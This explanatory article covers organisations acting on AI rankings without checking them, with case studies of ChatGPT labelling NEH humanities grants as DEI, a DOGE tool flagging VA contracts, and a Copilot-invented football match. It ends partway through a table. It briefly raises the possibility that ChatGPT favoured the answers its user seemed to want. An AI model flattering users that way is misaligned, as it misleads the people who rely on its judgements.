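# Unchecked AI rankings and evaluations in organisational decisions

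## What does it mean to act on AI output without checking it?

An organisation acts on AI output without checking it when its staff carry out a decision based on text from an AI system that nobody has first compared with evidence from another source. The output is often an "AI ranking", a term that covers putting items in order, scoring them, and sorting them into classes such as "keep" and "reject". Employers, funders and public bodies use AI tools to do this with applicants, grants, contracts or risks. The effects can be large. For example, ChatGPT played a part in ending more than 1,400 humanities grants.

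ChatGPT and Copilot are products built on language models. A language model is an AI system trained on a large body of text that answers written instructions by generating text. The prompt is the instruction plus any material the user pastes in. The criterion is the rule the user wants the model to rank the options by.

### How a language model produces a ranking

Suppose a user pastes ten project summaries into a language model and asks for a score out of ten for each. The model generates its answer in small pieces, each drawn according to its probability given the instruction, the summaries and the answer so far. It produces the scores in the same way as the words around them. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out that the score therefore depends on probability, so one application might get a 4 on four tries and a 5 on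 the next. A spreadsheet would instead multiply numbers by fixed weights, and anyone could retrace the calculation.

It is also unclear how much of an application affects its score. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several medium-sized models score 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The scores agreed weakly with the experts' scores, and the agreement was about the same whether the models received the full text or only the title and summary. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns and can hardly be called evaluations. The dataset is small and old, so the result may not generalise, but it shows that a score can look considered even when the body of the application made little difference to it.

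Right and wrong answers look alike because developers train models to produce plausible continuations of text, which need not be true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. Later training towards responses that people like can add to the problem, since people do not always like the truth.

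A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models give wrong answers. First, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Second, most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average,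 while admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests get models that answer even when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to models that reason at length or search for documents before answering.

A user can ask the model how sure it is. The reply is more generated text, as the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes, but that alone does not make it worthless. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models. They found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time (chance would be 50%). However, the two models made only nine and eight errors, and rewording the request for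 a confidence figure moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

Models' stated confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy on a task of judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average of 67%. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, and for some it went with fewer. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotype, so the error rates are weak evidence about other material. Still, scoring a grant application seems closer to Lee's task than to a trivia quiz, because no training text contains the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in small open models, the internal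 circuit behind the confidence figure depended on the answer already given and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct, which may explain the mismatch.

### From applications to action

A hypothetical foundation that exists to improve health care in remote villages has 300 applications and enough money to fund 60. A programme officer asks a language model to score each application from 1 to 10 and explain each score in one sentence, then uses the scores to make a list of 60 to fund and 240 to reject. The director presents the list to the board, the chair signs it, and the foundation sends the letters.

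A check is a comparison of the model's output with evidence that does not come from that output, made before anyone acts. The source material, the criterion and the prompt precede any output, but unless someone has looked them over, a later comparison will not mean much. At this foundation the work would look roughly like this:

1. Source material: the 300 applications. The officer counts the files and opens some of them to see that the model received every page and attachment.
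2. Criterion: "improves health care in remote villages". The officer writes down what counts as remote, then applies the rule by hand to ten applications while a colleague does the same separately. If they disagree, the rule needs work.
3. Prompt: the text that the model receives. The officer lays it beside the criterion. If the prompt has "rural" where the rule has "remote", the model is working from a different rule.
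4. Output: 300 scores with reasons. The officer draws a sample, low scores included, and compares each stated reason with the application.
5. List: the 60 and the 240. The officer looks for rows lost or shifted in copying, and asks someone who has not seen the scores to judge applications on both sides of the cut.
6. Presenter: the director. Before the meeting the director finds out what the officer compared with what, and tells the board how many applications no person has read.
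7. Approver: the chair, whose consent turns the list into an action. The chair opens a few applications from each side of the cut before signing.
8. Action: the letters. Staff match each letter to the approved list and to the applicant's file before they send it.

In a small organisation one person may be officer, presenter and approver at once, which leaves fewer occasions for anyone to notice a mistake.

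Asking the model again does not count as a check, because a second answer is only more output. When Meyer and colleagues generated three further answers to each question, all three agreed with the original mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Doubting an answer is not a check either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). The chair may feel uneasy about the list and sign it anyway. The officer may also verify carefully and still miss the error.

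### False facts, bad criteria and wrong orders

The foundation's list can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

The output may contain a false fact. For example, it gives application 112 a score of 2 because the applicant "names no partner clinic", but page four of the application names one. Such errors can happen even when the prompt contains the relevant text. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

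The foundation may have defined its criterion badly. If the officer wrote only "rural", a city hospital whose nurses drive out to mountain villages could get a 2, while a yoga studio in a commuter village gets a 9. Every statement in the output may be true, and the scores may fit the prompt, even though the prompt doesn't reflect the foundation's purpose.

The order may also be wrong, even when the facts are right and the criterion is clear. For example, the tool may rank application 41 above application 87 when the criterion, correctly applied, puts 87 first. If the mistake drops 87 below the cut, the result is a wrongful rejection, meaning that the tool has turned down an option it should have kept under the criterion. This error is the hardest of the three to prove. Thelwall and colleagues note that grant proposals have no gold standard of correct scores and that experts often disagree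 sharply about them. It seems fair to call an order wrong when it departs from the stated criterion, but not when a reasonable reader might have weighed the applications differently.

The director can sometimes spot a bad criterion by reading the output alone, but only if the output includes reasons. For example, "Scores 9 because the studio is located in a village" would alert anyone who knows the foundation's purpose. But the reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the score was produced. Nor does a clear explanation of an error mean that the model is accurate. In Lee's experiment, the least accurate model, once it had the true ages, produced explanations that identified its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases.

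Readers can seldom spot a false fact from the AI output alone. "Names no partner clinic" reads the same whether or not the application names one, so the only way to find out is to check the application. Blanchard and colleagues point out that hallucinated answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones, so the reader has to rely on a visible inconsistency, such as a reason that contradicts another line of the same output. Ranking errors are even harder to spot, because a numbered list looks much the same in any order. Someone would have to open applications 41 and 87 to see that they should change places.

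*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments with older models in which people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling of trust.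 Its causes include automation bias and lack of time. Acting on AI output without checking it differs from overreliance because it includes cases where the output happens to be right, as the foundation's unread list might be.

These ideas go back to research on cockpits and control rooms in the 1990s. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse". *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, described an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that their other instruments could not. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44 (errors of omission), while the students without an aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions (errors of commission).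 Across all 100 events they still did better than the others, with about 89 correct responses against 84. In later scenario studies, one set in a nuclear control room, Skitka put the computer's message and the gauge reading side by side, and the general preference for the computer disappeared. This suggests that the errors in the flying task came more from not looking at the gauges than from looking and discounting them. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more, although the experimenters' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

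Researchers have since applied the concept to other organisational decisions, including hiring, as in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. They do not yet know whether fluent generated text causes a stronger bias than cockpit displays did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

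### Pretext and bad luck

People sometimes describe AI use as unchecked when the output is really a pretext. Suppose the foundation's director had already decided to drop a troublesome applicant, and reworded the prompt until the model returned a low score. The output did not influence that decision. A useful test is to ask what would have happened if the output had been different. Staff who follow a list without checking it would have acted differently, while someone using the list as a pretext would have done the same thing and found another reason for it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe overreliance as typically unintentional, and as arising without a wish to offload responsibility.

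Following AI output unread and using it to justify a decision already made can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both leave a list, a signature and no sign of a check. Better evidence comes from what people wrote before they ran the prompt and what they did with any output that went against them. A single decision can also involve both. A board determined to halve its spending may not care which projects go, so it settles the size of the cut in advance and lets the unread output choose the projects. Offloading responsibility is also a matter of degree. In Skitka's flying experiment, the students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the task made more errors of both omission and commission.

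A checked decision can also turn out badly. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine project that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects, and argue that judging proposals by such outcomes is unfair to reasonable ideas. It is also unfair to judge the people who choose among proposals this way. The foundation's officer might compare the scores with the applications and the chair might read a sample, and a funded clinic could still close two years later because its only doctor moved away. The closure would not be evidence that either of them skipped a check. Likewise, if all 60 projects from an unread list did well, that would not mean the foundation had checked the list.

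## What part did ChatGPT play in ending more than 1,400 humanities grants?

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. ChatGPT labelled hundreds of the grants as related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and wrote the one-line reasons that appeared beside them on the cancellation lists, but it did not pick the grants on its own. The two officials who made the lists never compared those reasons with the grant applications.

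The details came out in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, a lawsuit against the government by scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record, and none dealt with ChatGPT. After the court ordered a wider search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, and the officials answered questions under oath. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* of 7 May 2026. Her tone is scornful in places, but she relies mostly on the officials' own emails, spreadsheets and testimony, and the government admitted some of the most awkward points.

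### Staff ratings and keyword lists

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" grants as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable", depending on how closely it seemed to relate to those subjects. The ratings did not end any grants by themselves, but Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, later testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible termination.

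The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up in 2025 to cut spending, then sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the NEH. Both were in their twenties, and neither had run a grant programme, judged the merit of a humanities project or worked in government before joining the administration. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. The "craziest" included a virtual-reality project about Mesa Verde National Park and a book on HIV/AIDS activism in prisons.

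A keyword search is crude, but anyone can rerun it and see why it picked out a grant. The problem here was the choice of keywords, because the law that set up the NEH directs it to support work reflecting the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". A search for "tribal" therefore marked projects as suspect for a feature that Congress had named as a reason to fund them.

On the day of the meeting Cavanaugh also sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back. The next day Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, sent the two men the staff ratings.

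Fox and Cavanaugh used three things from the staff spreadsheet: a short description of each project, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. Cavanaugh testified that they did not open the applications, the staff's earlier assessments or the projects' websites. He considered the descriptions thorough. When the NEH awards a grant, a panel of outside experts normally reads the proposal, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens reviews it before the chairman decides. Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations. In the few examples he gave, the grantee had broken the terms of the grant.

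### The prompt

Fox next turned to grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He testified that he wanted to find more grants to terminate. He pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the same prompt each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..."

Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" in the prompt made this worse, because even a slight connection counted. A history of segregation relates to diversity in some sense, whatever its author thinks of modern diversity programmes. The prompt did not distinguish between studying a subject and promoting a cause, and it did not allow answers such as "unclear" or "not enough information".

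Each piece of a model's text depends on what came before, so the explanation depended on the "Yes" that preceded it, unless the version Fox used worked through the question before replying. Either way, the limit of 120 characters, or about twenty words, left little room for an argument.

### Three misclassified grants

One grant supported the recovery of ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible. The researchers planned to use special imaging to read damaged manuscripts. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI because it would give insight into "Jewish thought". The project would do that, but the criterion was faulty because nobody had said whether studying ancient Jewish texts counts as DEI. Comparing the output with the application would not have exposed this error, so someone had to look at the prompt and ask what "DEI" was supposed to mean.

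Another grant, "How the City Became Plastic", paid for a history of how the plastics industry pressed American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT's explanation summarised this fairly well, without factual errors, and then added "#DEI". That classification was wrong even under a loose criterion. The dictionary definitions that McMahon quotes concern fair treatment and the inclusion of people who have faced exclusion, and nothing she quotes from the project description is about either. The prompt did not ask about environmental justice, which one might argue is linked to the project. Since the "Yes" counted against the project, this was a wrongful rejection.

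The third project would have tested a way to digitise flap books from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. These books have paper parts that readers lift, and the project aimed to let people still use the flaps on screen. ChatGPT wrote in its rationale that the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The quoted part of the description mentions only keeping the books interactive, so the inclusive purpose seems to be a hallucination. McDonald testified that the rationale "mischaracterizes the grant". To catch the error, a reader had to compare the rationale with the description, which was in the same spreadsheet.

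Some of ChatGPT's errors were even easier to catch, because its rationales would have looked odd to anyone who read them. It flagged a project to digitise Boston Pops radio concerts, reasoning that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. It also flagged an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because the work "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A whaling museum may have been flagged because it had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience around a whale skeleton.

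It isn't clear how common such errors were. McMahon writes of "countless" grants with no discernible link to DEI but gives no rate, and a rate can't be estimated from examples chosen to illustrate a ruling.

### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

The total of more than 1,400 is not the number that ChatGPT assessed, and neither is it the number that ChatGPT flagged. McMahon gives several figures that are easy to mix up:

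| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on Cavanaugh's "Biden Grants" list of 12 March |
| 1,162 | Rows in Fox's ChatGPT spreadsheet (rows 2 to 1163) |
| 1,057 | Grants that the government marked as DEI and terminated on that basis |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists "to cancel" |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

If each row of the spreadsheet holds one grant, ChatGPT assessed about 1,160 grants. It answered "No" for at least one, a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon does not say how many of the answers were "Yes".

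The figure of 1,057 is probably not the number of grants ChatGPT flagged, because Fox's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, and a grant could carry the DEI label because of either. It is also unclear which grants Fox entered into ChatGPT. McMahon writes at one point that he used it for grants that staff had rated "not applicable", and elsewhere that he entered each grant's description. She finds hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT answered "Yes" solely because a project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. It is safe to conclude that ChatGPT flagged at least several hundred grants and fewer than 1,162.

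Of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, 1,057 had a DEI label. ChatGPT supplied no ground for terminating the other 420 or so. DOGE cancelled those because they dated from the Biden administration or did not seem to fit the new administration's priorities.

### What the acting chairman knew

McDonald was the approver on paper. The lists Fox sent him had a "Yes" or "No" for each grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him where the rationales came from. He testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

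Under oath, McDonald disagreed with several of the rationales. ChatGPT had classed a plan to digitise African American newspapers from California as DEI because it shared "underrepresented voices", but McDonald did not think the grant involved DEI. He said the same of a grant to Seton Hall University for teaching about the Holocaust, and would not call it wasteful. These answers need some caution, because he gave them long after the event, with lawyers pointing him to the weakest examples.

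But McDonald had also objected at the time. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House or the budget office, and that the message was a "time pressure tactic". McDonald replied on 1 April that wherever the rationale itself made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". He asked Fox to let those grants continue, but conceded that "it's your decision".

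Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. Fox carried out most of the terminations on 2 April. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the NEH's official channels. One version said that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and gave no reason specific to the project.

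McDonald still maintained that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. His email suggests that she was right. McDonald, a senior official, noticed bad rationales before the letters went out, without knowing that ChatGPT had written them, but apparently had no power to act.

### Did Fox and Cavanaugh miss the errors, or not care?

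The two men may never have noticed how poor many of the rationales were. Neither had a background in the humanities, their spreadsheet had more than a thousand rows, and they tended to work fast. Cavanaugh complained that the work at the NEH had been "dragging out for two or three weeks". Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into his lists. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

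This would be overreliance on a large scale. Some of the testimony supports this, because Fox seems to have believed at least some of the labels. When lawyers asked him about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, he agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

The other possibility is that they wanted reasons to cancel grants and did not care whether the reasons were right. Copying the rationales unread fits this just as well, so it doesn't show which possibility is true. Better evidence is that Fox used the tool to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had cleared. Someone who wanted an accurate list would presumably also have looked for grants that the staff had rated too high, and McMahon describes no such search.

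Fox and Cavanaugh's response to McDonald's email of 1 April is even harder to explain as inattention. McDonald, the head of the agency, had warned them in writing that some of the rationales failed by their own logic. They could have reread the list, but they rejected the advice and went ahead.

A "No" from ChatGPT would probably have saved very few projects. About 420 grants without a DEI label ended up on the cancellation lists, and DOGE spared only about 40, so roughly nine in ten of the unlabelled grants were cancelled anyway. But Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" removed whatever small chance a project had.

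Indifference therefore seems to explain the outcome better than carelessness does, even if carelessness accounts for many of the individual labels. DOGE had largely decided how much to cut, and ChatGPT helped to justify the cuts. McMahon comes close to this view when she writes that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", but she was explaining why the grantees could sue as a group, not making a formal finding about what Fox and Cavanaugh had in mind.

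She also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred which answers Fox wanted and given them. Models sometimes favour the answer a user seems to want, but she cites no technical evidence that this happened here. The prompt did not mention cancellation, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No". The phrase "at all" and the missing definition could explain many of the odd answers even if ChatGPT made no such inference.

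### Who is responsible for ChatGPT's answers?

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the President's orders and reduced spending, and that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. By McMahon's account, it also argued that ChatGPT, rather than the government, had done any sorting by viewpoint, because Fox had used the tool only to bring out context and "inform" the DEI rationales.

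She rejected this outright. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and said that once officials act on its classifications, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who blames the software after filing a brief that cites cases invented by AI. Courts have punished lawyers for such filings.

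The holding depends on the government having adopted ChatGPT's output. McMahon did not need to consider an official who reads every answer and rejects the bad ones but misses one. Her reasoning would probably cover that official too, since the missed answer would still have become part of an official decision. But she is a trial judge, so her rulings do not bind other judges.

She found the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

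- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government penalised grantees for views it associated with DEI and for a perceived link to the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the government used traits such as race, religion and sex to select grants. ChatGPT had answered "Yes" to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, for instance, but "No" to the West Texas programme. Fox testified that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race.
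- DOGE had no legal power to end NEH grants. Congress had given authority over them to the agency's chairman.

None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes. If every label had been accurate, the government would still have cancelled grants because of the views they seemed to express, and DOGE would still have lacked the authority to do it. The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. That claim was closer to the problem of unchecked output, but McMahon left it undecided because the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear it, and because it would not have won the plaintiffs anything more. The case therefore establishes that the government is responsible for AI output it adopts,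 but not that acting on such output without checking it is unlawful in itself, so any legal duty of human review has to come from elsewhere.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected grantee. She also barred it from ending the grants again on the same or similar grounds. Her order did not require immediate payment, and the NEH could still manage the grants under lawful rules. The White House and the Department of Justice did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and it was not yet clear whether the government planned to appeal, according to Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

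## Where did the checks fail in other organisations?

Other organisations have relied on wrong output, but they skipped the check at different points. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an AI tool judged contracts by their first few pages. In England, a West Midlands Police report on public safety included a football match that Copilot had invented. The US immigration agency reportedly sent recruits on the wrong training course after a tool misclassified their résumés. Deloitte sold two governments reports that contained false references. Ireland's Publicjobs gave thousands of candidates wrong scores, apparently because of ordinary system failures, so this case helps show which of these problems have little to do with AI.

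### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for US military veterans, and pays private companies to support them. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. DOGE, which also ended the humanities grants, enlisted software engineer Sahil Lavingia to work on the VA's contracts. He had nearly 15 years' experience in software but none in health care or government. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of his contract-review tool the next day, using AI to help write the code.

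ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the tool's code and some of its results. It reported that the tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE", Lavingia's word for contracts that the VA could cancel. Lavingia blamed many of the tool's faults on the deadline. The VA counts 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day to finish in 30 days.

The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first time, it told the model to extract basic facts, such as the supplier and the total value, and to write "Not found" for anything missing. The second time, it told the model to decide whether the contract was munchable. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a VA contract contain little more than a summary. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as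 much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

The prompt, which Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints from ProPublica, sorted services by their distance from the patient:

- Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse. The model had to keep these contracts.
- Level 1 was necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. The model had to keep these too.
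- Level 2 and above was anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", which was munchable.

The prompt also marked as munchable any service that VA employees could easily provide themselves, along with DEI initiatives and a long list of "soft services".

Internet connections for VA offices failed the test of direct patient care. In one case, the model's stated reason was that internet service is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true, but the criterion was flawed because a hospital depends on many services that patients never see. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that deciding which jobs the VA could do itself takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing. The prompt gave the model no such information and the VA had a hiring freeze at the time, yet the model cited in-house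 staff as a reason in about a third of cases.

The prompt also contained conflicting instructions. One listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, while another was to keep contracts for the "maintenance of critical medical equipment". Much of healthcare technology management is equipment maintenance, so a repair contract could fall under either instruction.

The model made mistakes even where the prompt was clear. The prompt listed 17 kinds of audit, inspection and similar work to keep, including audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many such contracts. It called one contract a soft service even though it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". That contract seems to fit one of the prompt's exceptions, so it looks wrongly rejected.

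The prompt includes clarifications "based on past analysis errors", so someone had reviewed earlier output. But ProPublica found that all the clarifications addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia guessed that a DOGE colleague had complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". Reviewing only the contracts a tool did not flag will push it towards flagging more, and will not reveal any it flagged wrongly.

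### The $34 million contracts and the ceiling lifts

In a separate analysis of the prompt, ProPublica found that the model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. At that price, the contracts would cost more than $37 billion in total. Someone with no knowledge of health care could have caught the error by sorting the results by value, which would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times in a row.

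ProPublica calls the values hallucinations and gives some likely causes. The tool sometimes received an outdated version of a contract, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. The repetition suggests that one such number appears in many contracts, though ProPublica does not say so. The correct values were already in USASpending, a public database, so the tool did not need a language model to find them. Lavingia acknowledged the errors but said VA staff later corrected them.

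The wrong values may not have changed which contracts the tool flagged, because the second request used the contract's text again rather than the extracted value. But they would have misled anyone who used the results to estimate savings or decide which contracts to look at first.

The ceiling-lift contract shows a more serious problem. VA staff use ceiling lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves, and the contract was for maintaining the lifts at several medical centres, including three in Maryland. The model returned "Not found" for every field, so it had apparently extracted nothing. It still classed the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

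The contract calls the lifts "critical safety devices", and the prompt told the model to keep contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment. The answer options in the prompt help to explain the mistake. The model could answer "Not found" for a missing fact, but its decision had to be "munchable", "not munchable" or "N/A", which was reserved for changes to existing contracts. It had no option for "not enough information", so it made an assumption. A rule that sent every contract with empty fields to a person would have caught this one before anyone had to judge its merits.

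### Did anyone at the VA vet the list?

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he had put the munchable contracts at the top of a list, with the others below, and handed it to VA employees. He knew that others would vet the list, and he said that the VA ended no contract "without human review".

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, also pointed to human review, saying that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each decision several times. He added that the VA does not cancel services for veterans, or work it cannot do itself, without a contingency plan. He praised DOGE's work as setting a "commonsense precedent".

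These assurances may be true, but outsiders could not confirm them. Many VA employees told ProPublica that even they could not see who made the final decisions. Some said staff sometimes had little time to defend a contract in earlier rounds of DOGE cuts. One recalled having just a few hours, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, which is too few to explain a complicated contract to someone who hasn't read it. Those rounds took place before Lavingia arrived, so they are only weak evidence of how the VA handled his list.

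The number of cancellations suggests that the VA did not simply carry out the tool's recommendations. By June 2025 it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. Even if the tool had flagged all of them, more than 1,400 other flagged contracts would still have been running. The VA may have rejected those recommendations after a proper review, or it may not have acted on them yet.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another for analysing blood samples for VA research, and a third for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not published a reliable list of cancellations. VA staff might have chosen some of these contracts without the tool, so the count may include cancellations that the tool did not cause.

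Hospital staff also warned in internal emails about the loss of contracts to maintain cancer registries, which collect information on patients' treatment. DOGE had marked one of these contracts "for immediate termination", according to ProPublica's later report. The services that the prompt listed as munchable included "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which is roughly what cancer registries do. The tool may therefore have flagged the registries as instructed, although ProPublica does not say that the tool marked that contract.

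Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. They wrote that a list of cancelled contracts the VA had sent them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

The earliest missing check was on the source material. Someone could have read a few contracts and seen that the first 10,000 characters did not contain enough to answer the question. Nobody seems to have adequately checked the output before the list went to the VA either, although the leaked results came from early runs and may differ from the list Lavingia delivered. It is unclear whether the VA's later reviews made up for these missing checks.

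ProPublica exposed the errors because a source approached one of its reporters, Vernal Coleman, and later supplied the code and results on a memory card. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how the reporters then looked up flagged contracts on public websites and asked people on the ground what the contracts were for. Lavingia had published a version of the code in late March, with Elon Musk's approval. Outsiders could therefore inspect the prompt, but they needed the results to see what the model had done with it.

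### The football match that Copilot invented

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no away fans allowed. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which includes the police and other bodies, had recommended the ban, mainly because of advice from West Midlands Police.

The force told the group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. The Home Secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the force's evidence. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) writes that one interviewee traced the claim to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

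The force's witnesses described the search to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An officer had looked for Maccabi's earlier UK matches in a national football intelligence system and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played in the country before but that nobody had recorded any incidents. The MP Paul Kohler pointed out that finding nothing was itself an answer. The lack of reports was evidence, though not proof, that earlier visits had been peaceful. The officer instead searched elsewhere, and that search produced the invented match.

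West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have stopped the error, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not passed through it. Cooke also found that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. Any list of past results would have shown within a minute whether West Ham had played Maccabi.

### How much did the invented match matter?

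The order of events is important here, because the force gave the group more detail after the ban than before it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
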